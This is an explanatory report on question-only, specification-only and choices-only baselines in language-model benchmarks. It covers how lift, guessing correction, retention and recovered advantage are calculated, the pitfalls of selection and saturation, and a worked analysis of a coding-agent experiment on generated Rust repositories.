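# Question-Only and Specification-Only Baselines in Language-Model Benchmarks

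## What the baselines withhold and why they are run

Many benchmarks give a language model an object, such as a code repository, a document or a photograph, and score its answers to questions about it. Question-only and specification-only baselines are controls in which the same model answers the same questions without the object, so that researchers can see how much of the score depended on it.

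*Build-and-Find* (Lin, 2026), for instance, asked coding agents how a small web framework written in Rust composes its middleware stack, the series of layers a web request passes through before it reaches the code that answers it. In the correct option of the four, every piece of middleware implements one shared interface, and the framework keeps the pieces in a list, where the order of registration determines the order in which they run. In the wrong options, the framework folds over a list of closures, chooses middleware through a compile-time macro, or borrows its types from an existing library.

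A competent Rust programmer could well pick the right option without opening the repository, because it describes a common design and is the longest of the four. An agent that found the list in the source code and followed the dispatch logic would pick the same option, so their answers would look identical. The concern is realistic, since the agents that saw only Lin's questions got 97.2% of them right.

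### The conditions

The artifact is the object that a question is about and that the model should inspect. In Lin's experiment it is a repository. In others it is a document, an image, or a set of activations (the numbers a neural network computes as it runs). Artifact-conditioned accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly when it has the artifact.

The question-only baseline gives the same model the questions and any answer options but withholds the artifact. Researchers also call this closed-book, no-context or blind. The specification-only baseline also withholds the artifact but gives the model a written account of it or of the task, such as a list of requirements or a bug report. A choices-only baseline withholds both the artifact and the question, leaving only the answer options. The lift is artifact-conditioned accuracy minus a baseline's accuracy on the same questions,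 in percentage points.

| Condition | What the model sees | What the comparison should show |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact-conditioned | Question, options, artifact | The main score, to set against the others |
| Question-only | Question, options | How much the artifact adds to what the model brings with it |
| Specification-only | Question, options (if any), specification | Whether the written description already holds the answers |
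| Choices-only | Options | Whether the options give the answer away |
| Chance, or always the commonest answer | Nothing | The floor under all the other scores |

An evaluation can also withhold part of an artifact. In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about ten well-known Python projects under three conditions: with no repository, with the repository but all comments and documentation removed, and with the full repository. The difference between the first two conditions measures what the code contributes, and the difference between the last two measures what the documentation contributes. They describe the no-repository, or closed-book, condition as a measure of "Memorization / prior knowledge", a label that combines two different things.

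### Four ways to be right without the artifact

General knowledge is the most legitimate source of a baseline's correct answers. Lin's example is a database that uses write-ahead logging, recording each change in a log before applying it so that it can recover after a crash. Anyone who knows databases would expect this. Such an answer is legitimate, and a benchmark that excluded every sensible design choice would be a poor test of engineering.

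But general knowledge can pass for an effect of the material under test. Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, had a fixed panel of three language-model implementers migrate code from one database system, Oracle, to another, PostgreSQL, with and without an 18-document specification. In this design the specification is the thing withheld. The implementers' agreement with one another was 83.8% with it and 83.1% without it. Had nobody run the second arm, the 83.8% would have looked like the specification's doing, when most of it seems to be shared industry habit. (The specification did help elsewhere: the share of output that loaded without errors rose from 72.0% to 97.3%.)

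Answering from memorised text is harder to excuse than answering from general knowledge. *Code-QA-Bench* gives "Why does the ORM use lazy evaluation for querysets?" as an example question. A model might work this out from a general understanding of why programs delay expensive database queries, but it might also have read the project's documentation many times in training.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models remembered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects that models must fix by editing the code. A model first saw only the issue's identifier and a few fragments of its text, with no repository files, correct patch or tests. Human experts revealed more fragments round by round and checked each reply for task-specific details that the prompt had not yet supplied. For every model tested,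 more than 65% of the issues showed evidence of leakage, meaning that information about the answer had reached the model by an unintended route. For more than 18%, the model could recall details of the patch or the tests. The second figure is more telling because someone who knows a project well might guess from an issue which file is at fault, but is much less likely to guess the changed lines.

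Other evidence of memory is more indirect. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested models without tools on programming questions from Stack Overflow, and inferred from a pattern of scores that much of their performance came from earlier exposure to the question-answer pairs. A stricter approach is to check whether a model can reproduce the test item. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) sets three levels of proof: the model reproduces the whole question, the question with its options or passage, or all of that plus the reference answer.

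Even reproduction has an exception, because anyone who has seen one sentence of a WinoGrande pair can write the other. The benchmark consists of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, Sarah was a better surgeon than Maria, so one of them always got the easier cases. The answer is Maria, but it changes to Sarah when "easier" is replaced with "harder".

A shortcut is a regularity in the wording of a question or its answer options that gives the answer away without the intended work, knowledge of the world or memory of the test. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that, for questions about photographs that began "Do you see a", always answering "yes" scored 87%, because the people who wrote the questions were looking at the photographs and seldom asked about things that were not there. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train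 on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when one benchmark asked which of two objects was nearer, books were the nearer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024), models that saw only the answer options beat the score from always choosing the most common answer in 11 of 12 pairings of model and dataset.

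A model can also answer correctly by chance. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will average 62.5%. Free-text answers nearly eliminate lucky guesses but are harder to grade.

A question-only score cannot by itself tell any of these four apart. A score of 70% could reflect wide knowledge, a leaked test set, badly written options or some mixture of them. The expected score from pure guessing is known, but it is calculated from the number of options, not from the model's score.

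Separating the sources of a baseline's score takes a further experiment. To isolate memory, for example, Balepur and colleagues kept the question but replaced all four options with copies of the correct answer, so that only a remembered letter could help. Their models rarely beat the floor. Zhang and colleagues flag any question with a high closed-book score as possibly contaminated. This is reasonable as a warning, but a good guess about lazy evaluation would also trigger the flag.

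The score supports a more modest claim. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, notes that answering without tools does not prove memorisation, but no one can credit the success to retrieval. However, a model that could have guessed an answer may still have looked it up when it had the chance. Lin therefore treats the correctness of an answer and the sufficiency of its evidence separately, and checked a sample of correct answers to see whether the files the agent cited ruled out the other options.

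### Two uses for a specification

The specification-only condition serves two quite different purposes, and a high score is good news in one and bad news in the other.

A specification-only baseline can serve as a reference condition, supplying the needed information directly to show what score the questions allow. This works when someone built the artifact from a specification that contains the answers. In *Build-and-Find*, one agent writes a repository from a specification, and other agents, who never see that specification, answer questions about the repository. Every correct answer traces to a particular item in the specification. For example, the answer to a question about middleware traces to a requirement that a single shared interface handle all middleware and that registration order govern the calls.

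Lin then gave the specification to the answering agents, and they scored 99.9%, so the questions were answerable and the answer key agreed with its source. If the agents had scored only 80%, it would have been unfair to blame any repository for a similar result. However, a repository can depart from its specification, and the score from the specification then overstates what anyone could recover from the code.

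The same condition becomes a leakage test when the specification is part of the normal input. In SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which the Verified set comes, the model always receives the repository and the text of an issue, which is supposed to describe a problem but sometimes also contains the solution. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 model-written patches that had passed all their tests and found such cases among them. In one, from the mathematics library sympy, the issue included the exact code that the fix required, so a model could copy it. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) gives the share of such cases in that analysis as 32.67%. The figure covers only patches that passed, not the whole benchmark, and issues that contain their own solutions are presumably over-represented among those patches.

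That analysis relied on people reading the issues after the fact. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which models must fix real issues and supply machine-checked proofs, applies the test when selecting tasks. A mechanical screen first checks whether the specification mentions names or file paths that the fix will touch. An adversarial auditor then tries to reconstruct the true patch from the specification alone. The benchmark rejects the task if the screen finds such a mention or the auditor succeeds. It would therefore reject a specification that let a model score 99.9%, a result that was reassuring in Lin's experiment.

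### Where the baselines come from

The practice is older than today's language models. Goyal and colleagues trained a model on the questions of a large visual question-answering dataset without the images. It scored 48.2%, compared with 60.4% for the best model that was given the images.

Two groups found that models can often do natural language inference without seeing all of the input. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, conflicts with it, or neither. In principle, nobody can do this from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone and got 67.0% on the Stanford dataset SNLI, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018),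 in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% on the same data with a neural model.

The explanation was that the crowd workers, who had to invent a hypothesis for each label, fell into habits. To contradict a premise, they often used words like "nobody" and "never". To write something merely possible, they often added a purpose, for example that a woman selling bamboo sticks was doing it to provide for her family.

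Gururangan and colleagues called these traces "annotation artifacts", which gave "artifact" a second meaning in this literature. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses the word for flaws in a dataset, while Lin uses it for the repository under inspection. Brown and colleagues use it both ways in one paper. This report uses "artifact" only for the object that the model should inspect, and "shortcut" for a giveaway in the data.

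Kaushik and Lipton (2018) applied the same test to reading comprehension in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* They replaced passages or questions with random ones or gibberish, then retrained existing models on the altered data. On one of the twenty synthetic bAbI tasks, a model given the question but no usable passage scored 91%, compared with 93% for a model given both. The test could also show that a dataset did require the passage. On SQuAD, where the model must pick out a span of the passage as its answer, the question-only score fell from 79.1 to 4.0 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Kaushik and Lipton wanted every new reading dataset to include such baselines.

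These early baselines all learned from the dataset's own examples and had little general knowledge, so when they did well, the most likely cause was some regularity in the data. Researchers still train such models, but the usual baseline now is a large language model already trained on much of the internet. It is prompted with the questions but not the artifact, and with few or no worked examples. Balepur and colleagues named this a partial-input prompt. The model's answers can draw on general knowledge, such as the rough height of a refrigerator, but not on patterns specific to the test set, such as the books nearly always being nearer.

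Brown and colleagues measured how much blind scores depend on patterns in a benchmark as opposed to knowledge already in the model. They first tested Qwen2-7B, a fairly small language model, on a benchmark's questions without the visuals. Then they split the test set into parts, trained the model on the text and answers of all but one, and scored it on the remaining part, repeating this until they had covered every question. On VSI-Bench, which asks about spatial layout in videos, training raised the blind score by 17.9 points, so the benchmark contains patterns that a model can learn. On MMMU, which relies on academic knowledge, training made almost no difference, yet the much larger GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Blind success on MMMU therefore comes mostly from knowledge already in the model.

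A low score from a prompted baseline is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Before training, the same small model scored 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on MMStar, a benchmark of questions selected because they need the image. Both scores are close to chance. Training then raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points but the MMStar score by only 5.4.

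## How the gain over a baseline is calculated

Take an invented benchmark of 200 four-option questions about a code repository. A model answers each question twice, once with the repository and once without it, with these results:

| | Right without the repository | Wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the repository | 150 | 30 |
| Wrong with the repository | 6 | 14 |

The model answers 180 of the 200 questions correctly when it has the repository, so its artifact-conditioned accuracy, A, is 90%. It answers 156 correctly from the questions alone, so its question-only accuracy, Q, is 78%. Researchers use these two scores to calculate several measures of what the repository added, which can give conflicting results.

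### Lift

For this model, the lift is:

lift = A − Q = 90 − 78 = 12 percentage points

The 150 questions that the model got right in both conditions and the 14 it got wrong in both cancel out. Only the 36 discordant questions, whose result changed between conditions, affect the lift, which is again (30 − 6) / 200 = 12%. Lift is therefore the net of 30 questions gained and 6 lost. Something in the repository may have misled the model on those 6, or it may have missed them because its answers vary a little from run to run.

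The discordant questions also determine how precise the lift is. If each question scores +1 when the model got it right only with the repository, −1 when it got it right only without, and 0 otherwise, the average score is 0.12. The variance is the share of questions that changed minus the square of that average, or 36/200 − 0.12² = 0.1656. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the lift is 12 ± 5.6 points, or roughly 6 to 18. If the repository made no difference, gains and losses would be about equally common, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 would occur less than once in 10,000 times.

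A and Q alone do not determine the paired interval. Scores of 90% and 78% could come from 24 gains and no losses, which gives a paired interval of ±4.5 points, or from 44 gains and 20 losses, which gives ±7.7. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions gives ±7.1 in both cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluation, recommends computing differences question by question and reporting the paired standard error. Its advice is about comparing two models on one test, but it applies equally to one model under two conditions.

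Running every question ten times reduces the noise in a model's answers to the same question, but not the noise that comes from which questions are on the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two. The ten answers are also not ten independent observations, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, resamples all the answers to a question together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same for paraphrases of one question, and cites an estimate that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

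In Lin's experiment, agents with access to a working repository gave 22,140 answers, but to only 30 different questions. Lin drew 30 questions at random with replacement, recalculated the lift, repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. The interval was 5.8 points wide, whereas treating every answer as a separate question would have given a width of about 2 points.

### What lift does not identify

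A lift of 12 points does not show how many answers the model took from the repository. When it had the repository, the model may have looked up all 150 of the questions it got right both times, or it may have ignored the files and relied on what it already knew. The table would be the same in either case. Of the 180 correct answers, anything from about 30 to all 180 could have come from the repository, and even the 30 is uncertain because some of those may be lucky guesses. The same ambiguity applies to Lin's agents, whose lift was close to zero.

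Lift can also be misleadingly high when the material contains something besides the help it is supposed to provide. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed 7,554 public trials from SkillsBench, a benchmark that runs coding agents with and without "skills" (folders of instructions and scripts). The average lift was 18.7 points. On three tasks it averaged 74.6 points, and in all three the skill supplied a grading requirement that the task prompt had left out.

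One of these tasks asked for a distance in earthquake data. The grader accepted only answers within 0.01 km of its own, and only the skill named the map projection used to compute that answer. Zhang and Long gave the grader results from two other methods, one of them the great-circle distance. Both methods identified the right earthquake but scored zero. Some of the lift on that task presumably came from learning what the grader required. Nobody has rerun the agents with that requirement added to the prompt, so how much is unknown.

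### Correcting for guesses

With four options, some of the 156 correct answers in the question-only condition must be luck. Suppose the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among the options on the rest. If c is the chance of a correct guess, its expected score is k + (1 − k)c. Setting that equal to Q and solving for k gives the standard correction for guessing:

k = (Q − c) / (1 − c) = (0.78 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.71

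The same correction turns the invented model's 90% into 87%, so the corrected lift is 16 points instead of 12. The correction matters mainly when comparing benchmarks with different numbers of options, since a 12-point lift on yes-or-no questions would become 24 points.

The weak point is the assumption that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can always rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, so c should be 0.5, and a score of 78% means that it knows 56% of the answers, not 71%. A shortcut also raises c, for example if the correct option is usually the longest.

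When a simple rule does much better than chance, it is a better baseline than chance. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied methods that use the record of an agent's failed run to identify the step where it went wrong. Always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data, so they report a method's gain over the best simple rule. To avoid picking a rule that did well by luck, they choose the rule on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half, and average over many splits.

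### Retention

Retention is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that remains when the artifact is gone:

retention = (Q − c) / (A − c) = 0.53 / 0.65 ≈ 0.82

The raw ratio Q/A is 0.87 here. It is higher than the corrected ratio whenever A exceeds Q and c is above zero, because lucky guesses add the same amount to the numerator and the denominator. A model that could only guess without the repository would still have a raw ratio of 0.28, but a corrected ratio of zero.

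In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this measure to audit image benchmarks. They ran a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with and without the images. For each benchmark, they set c to the average of 1/(number of options) across its questions. The rows below include BLINK, which tests visual perception, and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams.

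| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected retention (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 (0.57 to 0.74) |
| HallusionBench, chance set to 0 | 59.8% | 47.5% | 0% | 0.79 | 0.79 (0.75 to 0.84) |
| HallusionBench, chance set to 50% | 59.8% | 47.5% | 50% | 0.79 | −0.26 (−0.67 to 0.04) |

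BLINK and MathVerse have similar raw ratios and similar lifts (8.4 and 7.1 points), but the model without images beat chance by only 3 points on BLINK, compared with 13 on MathVerse. Guessing alone would score 37.7% on BLINK because its questions have few options. This model can evidently get much of what it needs from the text of a MathVerse problem, but little from the text of a BLINK question.

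On HallusionBench, the result depends heavily on the chance level, c. The questions have yes-or-no answers, which suggests setting c to 50%, but one could also treat the replies as free text and set c to zero. Ye and colleagues report both. With c at zero, the model seems to keep four-fifths of its accuracy without the images, but with c at 50% it keeps none. The 50% setting seems more sensible, since a model that guessed at random would otherwise appear to know half the answers.

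Retention is also unreliable when a model barely beats chance even with the artifact, because A − c is close to zero. On a set of multiple-choice visual questions where chance was 26.8%, InternVL3-9B scored 29.4% with images. Its retention was −2.44, with an interval from −18 to 6.5, which is too wide to be informative. Another model, Gemma-3, scored 13.5% with images, which is below chance, and Ye and colleagues left its retention undefined.

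### Recovered advantage

Retention may be high because the questions don't need the artifact or because the model is bad at using it. A model that never opened the repository would have a retention of 1 even on questions that required it.

A reference condition helps to separate these explanations. Suppose someone finds the relevant lines of code for each of the 200 questions and pastes them into the prompt, and the model then scores 96%. Call this score R. Recovered advantage is the gain from the full artifact as a fraction of the gain from having the right information supplied directly:

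recovered advantage = (A − Q) / (R − Q) = 12 / 18 ≈ 0.67

The model gets two-thirds of the available benefit when it has to find the lines itself. Correcting all three scores for guessing would not change this figure, because the correction shifts and rescales each score in the same way, so c cancels.

*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) uses this ratio for questions about long documents, with annotated supporting passages as the reference. Xia defends it with a "joint-observability" argument that the ratio cannot be known unless Q, A and R are all measured on the same questions, with the same model and scoring rule. Xia illustrates this with two pairs of hypothetical systems.

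- Two systems both score 0.60 with the full document. Without it, one scores 0.10 and the other 0.50. The document was worth 0.50 to one and 0.10 to the other, and the score of 0.60 does not show which is which.
- Two systems both gain 0.30 from the document. Supplying the right passages would gain one of them 0.40 and the other 0.80. One has therefore recovered 75% of the possible benefit and the other 37.5%, although their lifts are equal.

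The distance between A and R does not determine recovered advantage either. If Q had been 88% instead of 78% in the invented example, the distance would still be 6 points, but recovered advantage would be 2/8, or 0.25. Xia adds that a search tool's success at finding the right passage is also not enough to measure the gain, because a model can receive the passage and still answer wrongly.

This algebra is elementary, but it matters in practice because evaluations commonly report only one or two of the three scores and then draw conclusions about how well a model uses its documents.

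A can exceed R, giving a ratio above 1, because the annotated passages may omit a neighbouring sentence or an alternative name that the full document contains. The ratio is negative if the document makes the model's answers worse. Xia clips the ratio to the range from 0 to 1 for his summary figures, but he also keeps the unclipped values because clipping hides both cases.

### Saturation

The denominator, R − Q, is how much room the artifact has to improve the score. In the invented example it is 18 points, or 36 questions, so one more correct answer with the repository raises recovered advantage by about 0.03.

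If a stronger model scores 95% from the questions alone and R is still 96%, the gap between them shrinks to two questions. The model's recovered advantage is then 0.5 if it scores 95.5% with the repository, 1.5 if it scores 96.5%, and −1 if it scores 94%. The lowest and highest of these scores differ by only five questions in 200, which a second run might easily produce. Yet the lowest implies that the repository hurt the model's performance, and the highest implies that it helped more than the answers' own source lines did.

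The calculation divides by zero when Q equals R and gives the wrong sign when Q is higher than R. For example, a model that scores 97% without the repository, 98% with it and 96% in the reference condition has gained one percentage point, but its recovered advantage would be −1.

Xia treats the ratio as valid only where R is greater than Q. He computes it separately for groups of similar questions, marks groups that fail this rule as invalid, and reports how many failed along with the plain scores for every question. A group can fail because the model already knows the answers, the supplied passages are too narrow, the surrounding text is useful, or the scoring method does not register the improvement. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, 9 or 10 of the 38 groups failed for each of the three main models. An average over the remaining groups describes only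 the questions where the evidence helped, so it is not a score for the whole benchmark.

The rule is only a minimum requirement. The stronger model in the invented example passes it, with R at 96% and Q at 95%, even though its ratio is worthless. A safer rule would require the whole 95% interval for R − Q to lie above zero.

Lift is not inflated in this way, but it cannot exceed 100 − Q, which is 22 points for the original model and 5 for the stronger one. Zhang and Long counted how often such limits applied in SkillsBench, which gives each pairing of an agent and a task at most three trials per condition. In 259 of 1,421 pairings, the agent passed every trial without the skill, so the skill could not produce a gain. In 823, the agent failed every trial without it, so the skill could not produce a loss. A lift near zero on a saturated task may therefore mean that the artifact does not help,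 or only that the baseline score was too high for a gain to appear.

### Keeping the two conditions alike

All of these formulas attribute the whole difference in scores to the artifact, which is fair only if nothing else changed. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) follows the basic procedure for images by removing the visual content, leaving the text unchanged, matching the two runs by question, and dropping any question missing from either run. Lin dropped 11 question-only runs in which agents had read files outside their workspace. He also dropped the matching with-repository runs (same agent, task and trial number), because otherwise the two averages would have covered different mixtures of agents.

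Answers in the wrong format are a common source of false gains. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) tested models on pairs of images with opposite correct answers, A for one and B for the other. Without the image the two questions are identical, so a model that always gives the same valid reply scores exactly 50%, and several models did. From that baseline, the largest possible gain is 50 points, but GPT-4o's accuracy was 65.6 points higher with images than without. Almost all of its replies without an image were neither A nor B, so the 65.6 points include both the benefit of seeing the images and the effect of failing to answer in the required format without them.

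Evaluators disagree about how to treat such replies. Xia counts an answer that the software cannot parse as wrong, which avoids quietly discarding difficult cases. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* treats it as an abstention when comparing models' votes. The choice matters most in the question-only condition, where a model may object that it has no repository. Suppose that 20 of the invented model's 44 wrong answers without the repository were such refusals. If it had guessed instead, it would have got about 5 of them right, raising Q to 80.5% and reducing the lift from 12 points to 9.5. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by telling the model, in the prompts for both conditions, to always give its best guess.

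Training can also differ between conditions. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026) reports the gain over a closed-book model as a fraction of the gap between closed-book and full-text scores. Models given a compressed document recovered 58% of the gap, but models trained with a constant input in place of the document still recovered 26%. The closed-book model did not receive this training, so a good part of the document's apparent benefit came from training. A fair baseline for a trained system is the same system trained without the artifact.

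A baseline that withholds the artifact may still give the model others of the same kind. In SkillsBench, one of the software frameworks that ran the agents came with 48 skills of its own. Zhang and Long report that these skills appeared in four of the six "no-skill" trials whose prompts the benchmark's maintainers had extracted.

### Selecting questions that are hard without the artifact

One remedy for a high Q is to calculate the lift only on the questions that the model fails without the artifact. If done carelessly, this produces a lift even when the artifact doesn't help.

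If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time without the artifact, it has about a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of succeeding in three independent trials and a 27% chance of failing at least once. In a benchmark made up entirely of such questions, designers who label a question "hard" after at least one failure in three trials will label about a quarter of them hard. The model's accuracy on the hard questions in those same trials will be only 63%, because the designers selected questions it had failed. If the artifact is useless, accuracy with it will be 90%, and the lift on the hard subset will appear to be 27 points. On fresh trials without the artifact, accuracy returns to 90% through regression to the mean, and the lift disappears.

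Zhang and Long measured the reverse of this effect. They picked the pairings of agent and task in which the agent did well without the skill, then compared results with and without it. On the trials used for picking, adding the skill seemed to lower the score by 16.1 points. On held-back trials, it lowered the score by 0.5 points, with an interval from −4.0 to +3.1. Almost all of the apparent harm came from selecting pairings whose baseline scores were high by luck.

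They also tested a policy of loading a skill only when the agent scored below 80% without it. In a replay of the recorded trials, the policy seemed to gain 2.9 points over always loading the skill. Then they shuffled the labels for which trials had used the skill, so that no real effect could remain, and the policy seemed to gain 4.5 points. On held-back trials, it gained 0.1 points. Shuffling the labels is an easy check that would catch a badly chosen "hard" subset just as well.

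The selection rule can change the subset greatly. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran a model three times on 522 visual reasoning tasks with the images and video removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time. A designer who wanted to discard tasks that models can solve without the visuals might discard 67 or 4, depending on the rule. One task asked whether a rowing boat had passed in front of or behind another boat. The model correctly answered "behind" once and gave the opposite answer on the other two attempts. Most of the 67 seem to be lucky guesses of this sort, and discarding them would remove sound questions.

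Lin's subset of ten "low-prior" questions, meant to be those that general knowledge helps with least, has a related weakness. A question qualified if fewer than 90% of agents answered it correctly in all three question-only trials. Even a question that agents get right 96% of the time would tend to qualify, because on average only 88% of them would get it right three times in a row. After Lin removed the runs in which agents had read outside files, four of the ten questions no longer met the criterion, and question-only accuracy on the ten was still 91.8%.

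The solution is to select on one set of runs and measure on another. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of whether models improve by training on their own output, selected problems of middling difficulty using eight attempts per problem. It then measured each problem again with 128 new attempts and used only the new results as its starting point. The average success rate moved from 52.2% to 55.2% when the problems were measured again. Some problems were easier or harder than intended, which made the study less sensitive but could not create a false gain. Similarly, questions should be labeled as hard without an artifact using one set of question-only runs, and the Q in the lift should come from another.

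### Usable information

Lift depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so the 150 questions that the invented model got right both times add nothing to it, even if the repository raised the model's confidence in the correct option from 55% to 99%. A measure from information theory can capture such changes in confidence.

The usual quantity, mutual information, does not suit the purpose because it ignores what a reader can do with a text. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes, yet it is useless to someone without the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore defines information relative to a family of predictors, written V, which might be all the versions of a particular language model that training could produce. Let H(Y) be the lowest average surprise about the answer Y that any predictor in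 V can achieve with an empty input. Surprise here is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer, in bits. Let H(Y | X) be the same quantity when the predictor also sees X. Then

usable information from X about Y = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

V-usable information equals ordinary mutual information if V, the family of models considered, contains every possible function. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) uses this measure to assess how hard a dataset is for a given kind of model. The less usable information the inputs contain, the harder the dataset. On SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, models' accuracy loosely tracked their usable information.

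An empty input is the wrong comparison for a benchmark with an artifact, since the question already says something about the answer. *Conditional probing* (2021) supplies the version that is needed, which measures what one input adds to another:

usable information from the artifact, given the question = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, artifact)

This is lift calculated with surprise instead of accuracy. Both terms include the question so that the difference measures what the artifact adds to it. Comparing a model given only the artifact with one given only the question would measure which is more informative alone, and an artifact could be less informative than the question while still adding something new.

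*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out a form of the measure for single questions. If the repository raises the probability of the correct option from 0.55 to 0.99, it supplies log₂(0.99 / 0.55), or about 0.85 bits. If it lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, it supplies −0.58 bits, and the model would have done better without it. Both could happen among the 150 questions that add nothing to lift.

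*Data Checklist* (2024), which uses these quantities to test datasets, notes that processing an input can also increase its usable information by making existing information easier to use. For example, a README file that only restates what the code does may help a real model a great deal, even though an ideal reader would learn nothing new from it.

The calculation is difficult in practice because it needs the probability that a model assigns to each answer, and an agent that writes a single letter into a file does not provide these probabilities. The definition also refers to the best predictor in the family, which is normally found by training one model for each condition. A prompted model is only one predictor, so if it reads the artifact poorly, the artifact will appear to lack information.

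The theory also doesn't show where the 150 answers came from. When the question and the repository are each enough to produce the answer, the repository adds almost no usable information beyond the question, whether or not the model read it.

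## An experiment with both controls on generated code

Coding agents increasingly work on code that other agents wrote, and two programs that pass the same tests can differ in how easily a newcomer works out their design. Lin created *Build-and-Find* to measure that difference. The experiment included both question-only and specification-only controls, and the results cast doubt on accuracy as a measure of what agents learn from a repository.

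### How the experiment worked

The experiment used two tasks, a small database and a small web framework, both in Rust. Each had a specification of intended behaviours and design choices, and 15 four-option questions, which Lin wrote with help from a language model. A "builder" agent received the specification and wrote a repository, typically about 4,200 lines of code. A "finder" agent then received the questions and a read-only copy of the repository, but not the specification. It inspected the files and recorded an answer to each question, with a short rationale and the files it had relied on.

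For the middleware question, a builder that follows the specification will keep the middleware in a list, in order of registration, and go through the list when a request arrives. A finder can search for the code that registers middleware, then for the code that dispatches a request, and compare what it finds with the four options.

Lin used six models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, MiMo-v2.5-pro and MiMo-v2.5. Each ran at high and low reasoning effort, making 12 configurations, and every configuration served as both builder and finder. Each configuration built both tasks twice, producing 48 repositories, and inspected every repository three times, for a total of 1,728 find runs. Lin planned 72 runs for each control (12 finders, two tasks, three trials).

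Seven of the 48 repositories failed to compile from their top directory, so the main analysis covers 41 repositories and 1,476 runs. In six of these seven, the builder had put the project one directory too deep, and the code compiled from that directory. The seventh contained no Rust source code.

### The result

| Condition | Runs | Correct answers | Difference from question-only, in points (95% interval) |
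|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only | 61 | 97.2% | |
| Specification-only | 72 | 99.9% | +2.7 (+1.0 to +5.0) |
| Repository that compiles | 1,476 | 96.7% | −0.4 (−3.2 to +2.6) |
| Repository that does not compile | 252 | 94.4% | −2.7 (−7.2 to +1.3) |

The differences compare runs matched by finder, task and trial, so the third row shows −0.4 rather than −0.5. Giving the agents a repository made no detectable difference to their accuracy. The lift was −1.7 points on the database and +0.9 on the web framework, and both intervals include zero.

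The question-only score left room for a gain of only 2.8 points, less than one question in 30, so this result does not show that the repositories were uninformative. A perfectly clear repository and a fairly unclear one could both have produced it.

With the specification-only score as the reference, the calculation of recovered advantage is:

recovered advantage = −0.4 / 2.7 ≈ −0.15

The point estimates imply that the repositories provided −15% of the benefit of the specification, but replacing −0.4 with the ends of its interval gives ratios from −1.2 to almost +1. The repositories could therefore have been harmful or nearly as good as the specification. The whole interval for the denominator lies above zero, which rules out dividing by a possible zero, but the ratio is still useless because the interval for the numerator is nearly 6 points wide, more than twice the size of the denominator.

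The repository with no Rust source code also serves as an accidental control. Even if the finders had answered every question about the other six failed repositories correctly, they would have needed to give the specified answer at least 60% of the time on this one to reach 94.4% over all seven.

### Why 98.9% is not the figure to compare

Lin also reports that finders scored 98.9% with the compiling repositories. This is 1.7 points above the question-only baseline, but it excludes questions whose specified answer the repository did not implement. The exclusion is fair when judging finders. If a builder ignored the specification and assembled its middleware with a macro, a finder that correctly reported the macro would otherwise be marked wrong.

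Leaving out pairs is not fair when calculating lift. Lin left out 23 of the 615 pairs (41 repositories with 15 questions each). The published totals imply that finders gave the specified answer on only about 40% of their attempts at those 23, so removing under 4% of the pairs raised the score by 2.2 points. The question-only runs involve no repository, so they have no equivalent questions to remove. Lin therefore compares the baseline only with the 96.7% score, which covers every question.

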